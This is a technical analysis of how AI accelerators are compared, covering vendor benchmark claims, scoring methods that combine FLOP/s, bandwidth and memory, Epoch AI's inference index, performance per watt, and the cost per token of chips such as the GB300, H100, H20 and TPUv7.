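- **Precision.** AMD's MI355X produced 3.1 times the throughput of the MI325X on Llama 2 70B, but Principled Technologies notes that the newer chip ran at FP4 and the older at FP8. The accuracy should match too. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) tested 103 public services and found 24 less accurate than its own copy of the same model.
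- **Context.** Inputs and outputs should be equally long, with the same share already cached, and both tests should count the same kinds of token.
- **Interactivity.** Both systems should give each user the same speed, by the same definition, with a similar wait for the first token.
- **System size.** The systems should have the same number of chips, or the claim should be per chip.
- **Date of software.** Both tests should use current software, with similar effort spent on tuning.

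In November 2026, Nvidia claimed that Vera Rubin NVL72 delivers over ten times as much throughput per kilowatt as GB300 NVL72 when each user receives at least 50 tokens per second. The claim is based on two Endpoints runs.

| | Vera Rubin NVL72 | GB300 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs used | 32 | 48 |
| Simultaneous requests | 1,024 | 48 |
| Output tokens per second | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Reported tokens per second, each user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
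| Time to first token, 90th percentile | 4.7 seconds | 2.3 seconds |
| Status on 9 November | Awaiting verification | Verified |

The model (Kimi K3) and the sessions are the same. The system sizes differ, but dividing by power corrects for that. Nvidia's footnote gives neither the precision nor the software versions, so those two checks fail for lack of information.

On interactivity, the most revealing check, both runs pass the 50-token minimum, but the GB300 has one request per GPU and the Rubin system has 32. The target evidently lies close to the GB300's top speed, where it can hardly batch requests, and this is why the gap per GPU is as large as 28-fold. The GB300 run also exceeded the target by 12%, so a slightly busier GB300 might still have passed and produced more. Its users waited half as long for their first token as the Rubin system's users did.

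The claim is accurate for a service that must give each user 50 tokens per second on this model, but it isn't a general measure of how much faster Rubin is. Nvidia also reports that Rubin gave each user three to five times the speed when both systems handled the same number of requests, which seems a better guide for services with looser targets. In August, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) had reported an advantage of up to 30 times on Nvidia's own agent tests, so the ratio clearly depends heavily on the workload and the point on the curve.

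### Do benchmarks favour established vendors?

Critics object that measured results reward mature software and large companies as much as good chips. A vendor with thousands of engineers can tune each model in a benchmark, while a smaller one may not enter. Koparkar (2026) points out in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* that only Nvidia's platform had results on every test in MLPerf Training 6.1. Vendors also help write the tests. *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0*, an MLCommons message, thanks task-force chairs from Nvidia, Dell and Krai. InferenceX is independent, but Quilici and colleagues thank long lists of Nvidia and AMD engineers for their contributions.

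Supporters of measuring delivered performance usually argue that weak software is a real defect because buyers can't use a chip without software. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024) tested the MI300X for five months and concluded that its specifications, which should have given it a huge advantage over the H100, did not represent the performance customers could expect. Benchmarks can also limit special tuning, as InferenceX does by mostly using public software and published settings. NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference* reports that results from AMD's partners came within 4% of AMD's own in MLPerf Inference 6.0, which suggests that AMD's scores did not depend on expertise that only AMD had.

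The largest vendors don't always offer the best performance per dollar. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX*, AMD's MI355X beat Nvidia's GB300 rack on this measure over part of the curve. However, the MI355X was running AMD's own serving software, and SemiAnalysis urges AMD to add the improvements to vLLM.

The reply works well for someone buying chips today, but less well for a regulator or analyst who wants to know what a chip could do in two years, or what a country could get from it by investing in software. A test of the MI300X before ROCm 7 would have understated its later training speed by a factor of three. For that purpose, a measured result is better treated as a dated lower bound, and the roofline calculation as an upper bound. The chip's true potential may be well below the upper bound, since part of the gap comes from clock frequencies that better software can't fully restore.

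## Combining several specifications into one score

An H20 has 0.15 times the peak FLOP/s of an H100, 1.19 times the memory bandwidth and 1.2 times the memory capacity. Anyone who wants a single number for the chip has to decide how much each ratio should count. An analyst can use one ratio alone, take a weighted average, or estimate how long a job would take on each chip. Estimating the time requires more information about the job, but it is the only one of these methods that follows from how chips work.

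### Ratios, averages and times

A bandwidth ratio needs only one figure from each specification sheet. It is a good guide to decode speed with few users, and it counts a GB300 as 2.4 H100s (8 TB/s ÷ 3.35 TB/s). But it leaves out everything else about a chip, so one Groq 3 LPU would count as 45 H100s even though its 500 MB of memory holds less than 1% of the 70-billion-weight model used in earlier examples.

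A weighted geometric mean combines the ratios by multiplication:

Score = (arithmetic ratio)^(1 − w) × (bandwidth ratio)^w

Here w is the weight given to bandwidth, between 0 and 1. With equal weights the H20 scores 0.42, and it ties with the H100 only when bandwidth gets about 91% of the weight. The method's one advantage is that the ratio between two chips' scores stays the same whichever chip serves as the baseline. Its weakness is that no job's speed scales this way. With equal weights, a chip with 100 times the H100's bandwidth and the same arithmetic speed would score 10. But a job that spends half its time on arithmetic could run at most twice as fast on that chip, because the arithmetic would take as long as before.

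Times add up, whereas speeds do not. As in the earlier calculation, whichever of arithmetic and memory access takes longer sets the length of each step. If an H100 spends part of its time on steps that arithmetic limits and the rest on steps that bandwidth limits, another chip's score is:

Score = 1 ÷ (arithmetic share ÷ arithmetic ratio + bandwidth share ÷ bandwidth ratio)

Each kind of work is weighted by its share of the H100's time. Suppose 90% of that time goes to bandwidth-limited work and 10% to arithmetic. If the H100's total time is 1, the H20 needs 0.9 ÷ 1.194, or 0.75, for the bandwidth-limited work and 0.1 ÷ 0.1496, or 0.67, for the arithmetic. It takes 1.42 times as long as the H100, so its score is 0.70 relative to the H100. Arithmetic takes up a tenth of the H100's time but nearly half of the H20's. The two chips tie only if bandwidth-limited work takes about 97% of the H100's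 time.

| Weight or time share of bandwidth | H20's score, geometric mean | H20's score, sum of times |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| 90% | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| 95% | 1.08 | 0.89 |
| 100% | 1.19 | 1.19 |

The methods agree when only one resource matters. In all other cases, the geometric mean gives the H20 a higher score, because high bandwidth offsets slow arithmetic more in the mean than it does in a real job.

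### Where the sum of times can go wrong

The share of time a workload spends limited by bandwidth or by compute depends on the chip running it. If the 90% bandwidth-limited share came from an H20 instead of an H100, the same calculation would make the H20 worth 1.09 H100s instead of 0.70. To compare two chips, a reader therefore needs to know which chip a service is "90% memory-bound" on.

Some work is also limited by bandwidth on the H100 but by arithmetic on the H20, because the H20's ridge point at 8 bits is 74 operations per byte and the H100's is about 591. If the bandwidth-limited work in the example did 150 operations per byte, arithmetic would limit it on the H20, and the H20's score would fall from 0.70 to 0.46. An analyst should therefore recalculate the limit for each step on each chip.

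The H20 scores better when a server overlaps arithmetic with memory access. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) describes chunked prefill, in which a server uses arithmetic units that decode leaves idle to start on the next batch of prompts. With perfect overlap, a job takes as long as its arithmetic or its memory access, whichever is longer. Memory would then limit both chips in the example, and the H20's score would rise to 1.19. The chips would tie at a bandwidth share of about 87%. These figures ignore the arithmetic that decode itself requires, so they are the best case for the H20. Real systems probably score between 0.70 and 1.19 on this job, a wide range for a calculation with only two resources.

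The largest omission is memory capacity. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) notes that neither the roofline formula nor the usual measures of arithmetic and bandwidth utilisation clearly show when a chip is idle for lack of memory capacity, and it adds a measure of the memory a job occupies. Including the capacity ratio in a geometric mean doesn't solve the problem, because extra capacity can be useless for one model and essential for another. With equal weights for arithmetic, bandwidth and capacity, an H20 would score 0.60 whichever model it runs. In the earlier comparison, extra memory put one H20 well ahead of one H100, but eight H20s still fell behind eight H100s.

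Memory capacity should be included in the time calculation, where it determines the largest batch unless users' speed requirements limit the batch first. The score then measures tokens per second instead of specifications.

The calculation should also cover the links between chips. The model in *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) includes arithmetic, memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and latency. It searches over batch sizes and ways of dividing the work among chips to find the fastest output for a single user at each cost per token. This search makes comparisons fairer because a set-up that suits one chip may use another poorly.

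### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

On 9 November 2026, Epoch AI published an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, presents it as a way to compare hardware for inference. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI developed the index because inference performance can improve much more than raw arithmetic speed suggests.

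According to Nexithon Technologies, the index estimates how much inference a chip can do on a fixed set of agentic workloads and expresses the result in GB300 equivalents. Fixing the workloads prevents a chip from looking better merely because someone tested it under easier conditions.

| Comparison, per chip | Inference Performance Index | 8-bit FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| GB300 against H100 | about 25 | 2.5 |
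| GB300 NVL72 against B300 HGX | about 1.9 | about 1.1 |

On agentic work, a GB300 in an NVL72, which joins 72 chips with fast links, is worth about 25 H100s. It is also worth about 1.9 times as much as a B300 in an HGX, the ordinary eight-chip server. The GB300 and B300 use the same generation of silicon, and Nexithon Technologies attributes the 1.9-fold gap to the size of the linked group. Together, the two results imply that a B300 in an eight-chip server is worth about 13 H100s, so most of the 25-fold gap would remain without the larger group.

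No weighted average of specifications could produce a ratio of 25, because an average, whether geometric or based on times, can't exceed its highest component. The GB300 has 2.5 times the H100's 8-bit speed, 2.4 times its bandwidth and 3.6 times its memory. Even comparing the GB300's FP4 speed with the H100's FP8 speed gives only 7.6. The index can go higher because memory and links affect how many requests a group of chips can handle together.

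### How small ratios become a large one

A rough calculation, separate from the index, shows the mechanism. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model, has about a trillion weights, which take up 500 GB at 4 bits each. Epoch AI put its cache at 280 MB for 8,000 tokens, so a 128,000-token request needs about 4.5 GB of cache. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists 640 GB of memory and 26.8 TB/s of bandwidth for a group of eight H100s. The table assumes each group keeps one copy of the weights, sets aside 10% of its memory and does only decode.

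| Kimi K2.6, 128,000-token contexts | Eight H100s | Eight B300s | 72 GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory left for caches (GB) | 76 | 1,574 | 18,130 |
| Requests held, per chip | 2 | 44 | 56 |
| Output tokens per second, per chip | 94 | 1,350 | 1,740 |
| Relative to the H100 | 1 | 14 | 19 |

The weights take up most of the H100 server's memory, leaving room for only 16 requests, so the server produces 16 tokens each time it reads the weights. The newer chips have room for many more requests and read memory faster.

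This 19-fold lead depends heavily on the assumptions, however. Without the 10% reserve, it falls to about 11-fold. It also assumes that each H100 server holds its own copy of the weights. If two H100 servers could share one copy over a link that added no delay, they would hold 145 requests between them, and the GB300's lead would shrink to about 4-fold. If 72 H100s could share one copy this way, the lead would be 2.6-fold, close to the bandwidth ratio.

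Links between servers add delay, but operators still spread large models over several servers. An index that limited H100s to groups of eight could exaggerate the GB300's lead, while one that ignored this delay would understate it. Assumptions about links may therefore affect the result more than the weights given to arithmetic and bandwidth.

### Checking modelled scores against measurements

Epoch AI's May 2026 study of global inference capacity, which uses a simpler model separate from the index, gives an idea of how accurate this kind of model can be. For Kimi K2.6 on a GB200 NVL72, with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, the study estimates that a batch of B requests needs 1.5 × B milliseconds of arithmetic and 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds of memory access. The fixed 869 milliseconds is mostly the time to read the weights 1,000 times. The longer of the two times determines how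 long the batch takes, so memory bandwidth is the limit up to about 869 simultaneous requests and arithmetic is the limit beyond that.

Epoch AI then fitted the model to 111 benchmark runs of the closely related Kimi K2.5 on Nvidia GPUs. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak bandwidth, with a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. With those corrections, the estimate for a GB200 rack fell from 640,000 output tokens per second to 400,000. The uncorrected estimates were too high, and the corrected ones matched the benchmark runs reasonably well.

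These efficiencies also affect comparisons between chips. If an H100 running at peak rates would split its time equally between arithmetic and memory, memory takes 68% of the time at the fitted efficiencies. The H20's score on the sum of times then rises from 0.27 to 0.37, assuming it has the same efficiencies.

That assumption is doubtful for chips with different links. Epoch AI's May model did not calculate communication between GPUs separately, so the 30% includes time that chips spent exchanging data and would be wrong for a chip with much slower or faster links. The new index is a clear improvement because it includes communication explicitly.

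Measurements support the index's general finding that links and memory can matter more than FLOP/s, but not its exact ratios. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) cites SemiAnalysis tests of DeepSeek R1 in which a B200 produced 941 tokens per second in an eight-chip server and 4,130 in a 72-chip rack. This 4.4-fold gap is much larger than the index's 1.9-fold gap, but the tests used an older chip, a different model and probably a different speed per user.

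Artificial Analysis's AA-AgentPerf benchmark replays coding-agent sessions to find how many agents a system can serve within set limits on speed and waiting time. Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* that the GB300 was 20 times as fast as Nvidia's Hopper generation on this test. This result is of the same order as the index's figure of 25, but it is not a direct check on the index, because the benchmark's main measure is agents per megawatt and Hopper includes the H200, which has far more memory than the H100.

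### A separate model for each architecture

In *The case for fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, Shafiq and Biewer (2026) doubt that any single measure can cover GPUs, SRAM chips, dataflow chips and designs that fix one AI model in silicon. They argue that FLOP/s and bandwidth describe theoretical limits, become harder to compare as designs diverge, and do not capture improvements in how companies design and manufacture chips. They propose a separate model of progress for each type of architecture.

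Each model would follow what limits its architecture in chip design, in the processes for designing and making the chip, and in data-centre use. Cerebras depends partly on whether its manufacturer, TSMC, can produce connections across a whole wafer in volume. Groq's chips need a lot of expensive SRAM, and many processors are needed to hold one AI model. The largest loss for GPUs comes from poor utilisation in the data centre. An analyst would record the current constraint, track work on removing it, and estimate the effect if that work succeeded.

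This approach should be better at predicting sudden changes. A cheaper way to make SRAM would not show up in a trend line for HBM bandwidth, but it would matter a great deal in a model of Groq's constraints. However, Shafiq and Biewer expect GPU-based designs to remain dominant until about 2028, so extrapolating from current trends may not cause large errors before then. They have not yet published a detailed method.

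Using a separate model for each architecture makes chips harder to compare. A profile of Groq and a profile of Nvidia might both be accurate without showing how many LPUs do the work of one GPU. Someone with a list of mixed chips could not add up their compute or tell which of two data centres had more. One way to restore comparability would be for every architecture's model to produce the same output, such as tokens per second from a named AI model at a stated speed per user, even if each calculated it differently. But a common output requires a common workload, and a chip with one AI model fixed in silicon would score zero on a workload that used any other.

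A reader of their article suggested the opposite remedy, a single measure based on information theory that would apply to any hardware that moves and processes data. It would compare the information a chip handles while running with its channel capacity, the most it could handle in principle. The reader argued that SRAM designs fit this scheme because they differ from other chips only in the location, amount and speed of their memory. A universal unit would help with unusual designs, but the upper limit would still be a peak, and how close a chip came to it would still depend on the job and the software.

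### Three objections to any score

Weighted scores are often criticized for assuming one workload, but every score here does so, including those without visible weights. A bandwidth ratio describes decode with few users, and peak FLOP/s come closest to describing training. The geometric mean has the most serious form of this problem because its weights don't correspond to anything measurable, so no one can correct them. Time shares can be measured, but they change quickly with the workload. In Epoch AI's May model, arithmetic becomes the limit at 869 simultaneous requests when the input is 8,000 tokens long, but at 130 when it is 25,000 tokens long.

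The index has the same limitation, since its 25-fold ratio applies to the agentic work it models. For a large training run, the 2.5-fold ratio of 8-bit speeds is probably a better starting point. Shafiq and Biewer avoid choosing weights only if they don't compare architectures. The simplest solution is to publish separate scores for several named jobs. An H20 would score 0.15 on arithmetic-limited training, 1.19 on decode with few users and 0.70 on the mixed job above, and readers could use the score for the job closest to their own work. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* similarly recommends testing arithmetic, memory and network speed separately, alongside benchmarks of whole models.

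Models and software also change faster than an index can. SemiAnalysis's fixed-length tests did not resemble real use, so it spent more than $3 million on the AgentX dataset. Software can change even faster. Wing VC reports that AMD's MI355X went from 192 to 3,660 tokens per second running the model Qwen3.5 between February and May 2026, after three changes to an open-source serving program. In November, doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) described software that made DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash run faster on B200s than on any comparable published GB300 set-up.

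A bandwidth ratio or geometric mean would not have changed in either case. That makes them stable, but they can become poor guides without any visible sign. A time-based score can use a new model or new efficiencies, but the revised scores are then not comparable with the old ones. The same applies to growth rates, such as the 4.6-fold rise in agentic inference capacity over one year that Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates from the index and chip sales. The remedy is to rescore older chips whenever the workload changes and to publish both versions for a time. Shafiq and Biewer's profiles would take more work to keep current, since every architecture needs its own revisions.

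Third, designers may build to the score, especially if it determines which chips they can export. An equal-weight geometric mean is easier to exploit than a sum of times. Starting from an H100, each doubling of bandwidth raises the geometric mean by 41%, without limit, so eight times the bandwidth would give a score of 2.8. With a sum of times with equal shares, the same change gives 1.8, and no amount of bandwidth could raise the score above 2. Under the sum of times, a designer has to improve whatever is currently slowest, which is also what a user with that workload would want.

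Benchmarks have a similar problem with software. SemiAnalysis notes that companies often submit programs built for a test that don't reflect real performance. But the improvements that AgentX prompted in public software suggest that tuning to a realistic test can be useful. Shafiq and Biewer's separate profiles would avoid giving designers a single number to aim at, but would also leave buyers without one to use.

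Even the sum of times misses changes to any resource it leaves out. A designer could halve an H100's memory to 40 GB without changing its score on any of the three simple methods, even though the 70-billion-weight model would no longer fit. A score that includes memory capacity and links would reflect this change. It could still rank a chip that suits agents above one that suits training, so buyers would need to check the workload before relying on it.

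## Performance per watt and total cost of ownership

The best chip for an operator is the one that does the most useful work per unit of the operator's scarcest resource. An operator with a fixed budget should compare tokens per dollar, and one whose building can't get more electricity should compare tokens per megawatt. If chips are scarce, because of export controls or a long waiting list, tokens per chip matter most. Operators can then tolerate high power use, which is why a system like Huawei's CloudMatrix can make sense in China.

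These measures can rank the same two chips differently on the same test. The table gives three cases from SemiAnalysis' benchmark pages, starting with *GLM 5.3 744B — GB200 NVL72 vs GB300 NVL72*.

| Chips compared | More tokens per chip | More tokens per dollar | More tokens per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 and GB300, at 135 tokens per second per user | GB300, by 17% | GB200, by 7% | GB300, by 3% |
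| B200 and GB200, at the highest speed compared | GB200, by 5% | B200, by 2% | B200, by 4% |
| B200 and GB300, at 150 tokens per second per user | GB300, by 27% | B200, by 5% | GB300, by 2% |

The GB300 costs more per token than the GB200 because it produces 17% more tokens but costs 24% more per hour to own. Most of these margins are small, and SemiAnalysis interpolates them between measured points, so a software update could reverse them. They also depend on speed, and at 187 tokens per second per user, the GB200 is ahead of the GB300 on all three measures.

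### Which power figure to use

The power figure on a specification sheet is usually thermal design power (TDP), the most power a chip is designed to draw continuously. It leaves out the rest of the server, the network, losses in power conversion, and cooling. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* lists a TDP of 1.4 kW per chip, but 2.12 kW with these included. For the GB200, SemiAnalysis gives 1.2 kW and 1.87 kW. Planning a site from TDP alone therefore overestimates the number of chips the site can power by about 50%.

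Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures a site's own overhead as total site power divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. SemiAnalysis' *Power usage effectiveness* contrasts a PUE of 1.5 with the 1.1 or less that modern AI sites aim for. A 100 MW site has 91 MW for equipment at a PUE of 1.1 and 67 MW at 1.5, so the more efficient site can run 36% more of the same chips. If the GB300's 2.12 kW assumes a PUE of 1.1, each chip accounts for about 1.93 kW inside the rack, and a 72-chip rack draws about 139 kW.

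The choice of figure can change a comparison considerably, as the AgentPerf benchmark shows. AgentPerf counts how many coding agents a system can serve at once. Its sessions run up to 200 turns, with an average input of about 27,000 tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026). In the slowest tier, three-quarters of requests must run at 20 tokens per second or more, and 95% must get their first token within ten seconds. The launch results in June 2026 used DeepSeek V4 Pro.

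Nvidia reports that the GB300 served 57.5 agents per chip and 61,400 per megawatt, compared with 1.4 and 2,600 for the H200. That is about 41 times as many per chip and 24 times as many per megawatt. Artificial Analysis and one Nvidia post give the speed target as 20 tokens per second, but Nvidia's technical post gives it as 30. Nvidia tuned the GB300 system, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 itself and warned that a vendor might get more out of it. The H200 is also at a disadvantage because DeepSeek V4 Pro's weights, at 4 bits, take up about 800 GB of the 1,128 GB of memory in an eight-chip server.

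AgentPerf counts only the measured power of the chip and its memory. Dividing agents per chip by agents per megawatt gives about 0.54 kW per H200 and 0.94 kW per GB300. The table applies other power figures to the same result. The site figures come from an Nvidia comparison, and the server figure for the GB300 is for the closely related B300.

| Power counted, per chip | H200 (kW) | GB300 (kW) | GB300's lead in agents per megawatt |
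|---|---|---|---|
| Chip rating | 0.70 | 1.40 | 21-fold |
| Measured draw of chip and memory | 0.54 | 0.94 | 24-fold |
| Share of an eight-chip server's maximum | 1.28 | 1.89 | 28-fold |
| Whole site, provisioned | 1.67 | 2.14 | 32-fold |

The GB300's lead over the H200 in performance per watt grows as the power figure includes more of the site's equipment, because that equipment adds a larger percentage to the H200's power than to the GB300's.

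An operator filling a site with a fixed grid connection should use provisioned site power. InferenceX does this, according to SemiAnalysis' *Tokens per megawatt*. An electricity bill depends on average consumption, including the site's overhead. Measured chip power is most useful for comparing the chips' own efficiency. By November, Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* had replaced the count of agents with a curve of throughput against speed. It still used measured chip power, but also gave throughput per dollar of rental cost.

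### How one pair of chips gets multipliers from 10 to 80

Nvidia has published many figures for the GB300's advantage over its Hopper generation in tokens or agents per megawatt. They appear in Nvidia's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency*, Eassa's *New SemiAnalysis InferenceX Data Shows NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra Delivers up to 50x*, and posts on AgentX and AgentPerf.

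| Model and test | GB300's claimed lead, per megawatt |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, InferenceX | up to 10-fold |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, AgentX | up to 15-fold |
| GLM 5.1, InferenceX | up to 20-fold |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, AgentPerf | up to 20-fold |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, InferenceX | up to 25-fold |
| DeepSeek R1, InferenceX with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out | up to 40-fold |
| Low-latency serving, InferenceX, early 2026 | up to 50-fold |
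| Kimi K3, AgentX | about 80-fold |

Different claims about a new chip's advantage over an older one can all be accurate, because the ratio depends on the speed each user gets. "Up to" figures usually come from speeds near the older chip's limit, where it can hardly batch requests. According to a SemiWiki forum summary of SemiAnalysis' results, Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks produce 9.7 to 65 times as many tokens per dollar as Hopper, depending on latency alone.

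Test results for Vera Rubin, the successor to the GB300, show the same pattern in more detail. CoreWeave ran DeepSeek R1 on a pre-production rack. In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) compared CoreWeave's results, which they had not verified, with their own from July 2026.

| Tokens per second, each user | Rubin's lead per megawatt over the GB300 |
|---|---|
| Up to 100 | about 2-fold |
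| 200 | about 4-fold |
| 300 | 5.4-fold |
| 350 | no ratio, because the GB300 cannot run at this speed |

The age of the software can also affect a comparison as much as the choice of chip does. CoreWeave announced a tenfold lead over a GB200 running software from 2025, but the lead is much smaller against current software. Nvidia says performance per watt on DeepSeek V4 improved by up to five times in one month.

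Nvidia's claim of a 30-fold lead for Rubin over the GB300, reported by Koparkar, comes from a different test, DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX, at 160 tokens per second per user. The result was still awaiting SemiAnalysis' review when Nvidia published it. A chart Nvidia presented at Hot Chips, described by ServeTheHome, shows both a 10-fold and a 30-fold lead on the same curve, with the larger lead at higher speed.

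Model size also affects the ratio. Kimi K3 does not fit on an eight-chip H200 server even at 4 bits, which probably explains much of the 80-fold figure.

The same test result gives different multipliers depending on whether performance is measured per chip, per megawatt or per dollar. Nvidia lists 90 tokens per second per H200 and 6,000 per GB300, a 67-fold lead per chip. The lead falls to about 50-fold per megawatt because the GB300 draws 1.3 times the power, and to about 35-fold per dollar because it costs 1.9 times as much per hour.

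Nvidia contrasts these results with the GB300's only twofold lead over the H200 in FLOP/s per dollar to argue that peak figures miss most of the improvement. The general point is fair, but the twofold figure compares different number formats. The underlying per-dollar figures imply about 3,950 TFLOP/s for the H200, which is its FP8 peak with sparsity, and 14,800 TFLOP/s for the GB300, which is roughly its dense FP4 peak. The GB300's lead per dollar is only about 1.3-fold when both chips use dense FP8, and fourfold when each uses its fastest dense format.

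### From the price of a chip to the price of a token

Total cost of ownership (TCO) covers everything an operator pays for over a chip's life. As an hourly rate, it is:

Cost per chip-hour = (yearly payments on chip, server and network + building + staff and maintenance) ÷ 8,760 + power in kW × site overhead × electricity price per kWh

The building and staff costs are yearly amounts per chip, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The yearly payments depend on the purchase price P, the cost of capital r and the useful life in years n:

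Yearly payment = P × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

An hourly cost can then be turned into a cost per token:

Cost per million tokens = cost per chip-hour × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × tokens per second × utilisation)

Utilisation here is the share of time that the chip produces tokens at the stated rate, and is unrelated to MFU. The operator pays for the chip even when it is idle, so a service that is busy half the time costs nearly twice as much per token as one that is always busy.

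A chip that costs $40,000 and draws 1.4 kW accounts for 1.82 kW at an overhead factor of 1.3, or about 63,800 kWh over four years. At $0.08 per kWh, that electricity costs about $5,100, or 13% of the purchase price. If the operator borrows the $40,000 at 10%, the interest comes to about $10,500, roughly twice the electricity bill. Counting only the chip, its financing and its electricity, the operator pays $1.59 per hour.

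| Change to the example | Effect on cost per token |
|---|---|
| Electricity price doubles to $0.16 per kWh | +9% |
| Cost of capital rises from 10% to 15% | +10% |
| Useful life falls from four years to three | +25% |
| Utilisation halves, with no saving in power | +100% |

Electricity makes up an even smaller share of total cost in real figures for 2026. SemiAnalysis estimates that a GB300 costs a large cloud company $2.31 an hour to own, including its share of the server, network and building. At $0.08 per kWh, its 2.12 kW of site power costs $0.17 an hour, or 7% of the total. Doubling the electricity price would raise the cost of each token by about 7%. Whether a company owns the chip or rents it affects cost far more, since the same chip rents for $5.00 an hour at retail.

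The cost per token also depends on the speed delivered to each user. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T — B300 vs GB300 NVL72 Performance per Dollar*, the B300 and GB300 cost almost the same per hour, at $2.26 and $2.31. At 70 tokens per second per user, a million tokens cost $0.037 on the B300 and $0.009 on the GB300. At 151 tokens per second, the B300 is cheaper, at $0.121 compared with $0.179. The GB300 set-up handled about 530 requests at once at the slower speed but only about one at the faster speed, which wastes the advantage of its larger scale-up domain.

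Those figures probably make the GB300 look better than it is where prefill and decode run on separate chips. In those set-ups, SemiAnalysis divides by the number of prefill chips or decode chips rather than the total, and it warns that the results are not directly comparable with those from ordinary set-ups.

### Google's TPUv7 against the B200 and B300

TPUv7, or Ironwood, does well on cost even though it is rarely the fastest chip. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports the first independent inference tests of it, comparing it with the B200 and B300 on Qwen3.5 397B. The tests of all three used FP8, 8,000-token inputs and 1,000-token outputs, and ran prefill and decode on the same chips.

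| | TPUv7 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per million tokens at 100 tokens per second per user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Tokens per second per chip at 20 tokens per second per user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Average time to first token with 256 requests at once | 5.4 seconds | 3.8 seconds | 2.4 seconds |

The token counts include input. At the slower speed, the TPU produced 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the B300, but its users waited longest for an answer to begin. The B200 was cheaper at a few operating points, including those with a median response time of about 30 seconds.

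Nearly all of that 50% lead comes from price. The TPU produced only 5% more tokens than the B200, and the rest of the lead implies that a buyer pays about $1.21 an hour for it, compared with $1.73 for the B200. SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* puts Google's own cost at $1.03 an hour, which raises the lead to 77% over the B200 and 130% over the B300. The $1.03 figure is the right one for Google's own services, and $1.21 is right for a customer deciding what to buy.

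At most speeds, the TPU produced fewer tokens per chip than its rivals. An operator who could get only a fixed number of chips would therefore usually do better with Nvidia's, although one with a fixed budget would usually do better with Google's.

The comparison also excludes FP4, which TPUv7 lacks. Nvidia's chips regained the lead when they used FP4, with some loss of quality. They also led by about 30% in performance per dollar at moderate response times when a GB300 rack ran prefill and decode on separate chips and the TPU did not.

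By November the TPU software had improved, and *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reported results for agent sessions. On GLM 5.2 at FP8, TPUv7 delivered 1.2 to 2.7 times as many tokens per dollar as the B200, B300 and AMD's MI355X, at speeds from 60 to 300 tokens per second per user. On Kimi K3 it was roughly level with the GB300 rack. On Qwen3.5 it beat the GB300 at FP8 at every speed, and Nvidia's first attempt to respond with FP4 was still 1.64 times worse per dollar over most of the range. These rankings depend on SemiAnalysis' estimates of ownership cost, so a buyer with a different quote would need to recalculate tokens per dollar.

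### A high electricity price and a cap on power

A high electricity price and a limited power supply affect the choice of chip differently. In the GLM 5.3 test at 135 tokens per second per user, the GB200 was about 7% cheaper per token and the GB300 used about 3% less energy per token. The electricity price would have to rise by about $2.40 per kWh, thirty times the price in the example, before the GB300's energy saving made up for its higher cost. But an operator with spare money and a fixed number of megawatts should choose the GB300 at any electricity price.

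The cap also makes each megawatt very valuable. One megawatt supports about 470 GB300s, which would bring in about $20.7 million a year if they were always rented at the retail price of $5.00 an hour each. A megawatt of electricity costs about $0.7 million a year at $0.08 per kWh. An operator with that revenue could pay an extra $1.27 per kWh before its margin over the cost of ownership disappeared, so paying well above the normal price to get power a year sooner can be sensible.

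### Does power limit American data centres?

Many in the industry see power as a major constraint on building AI data centres. SemiAnalysis' *Thermal design power* calls it the binding constraint, ahead of capital in many markets, and SemiAnalysis' *Energy per token* makes a similar claim. Nvidia calls power an inescapable constraint, and Artificial Analysis originally ranked systems by agents per megawatt for the same reason.

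These are judgements, and Nvidia has an obvious interest in a measure on which its newest racks do well. Figures on how many finished chips are waiting for a building with electricity would be much stronger evidence. Nvidia has software for running up to 40% more GPUs on the same power budget by moving power between chips as their needs change. This is some indirect evidence that power is scarcer than chips, since the software would be of little use to operators who had more power than chips. Nvidia also says that as little as 60% of a site's electricity may go to useful AI work. That is plausible, since the GB300's rated 1.4 kW is only 66% of its share of site power.

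Demand for AI chips still outstripped supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A company that can't get enough chips may have power to spare. Memory is part of this shortage, and a rise of about 35% in HBM prices between 2023 and 2025 suggests that its supply was already tight.

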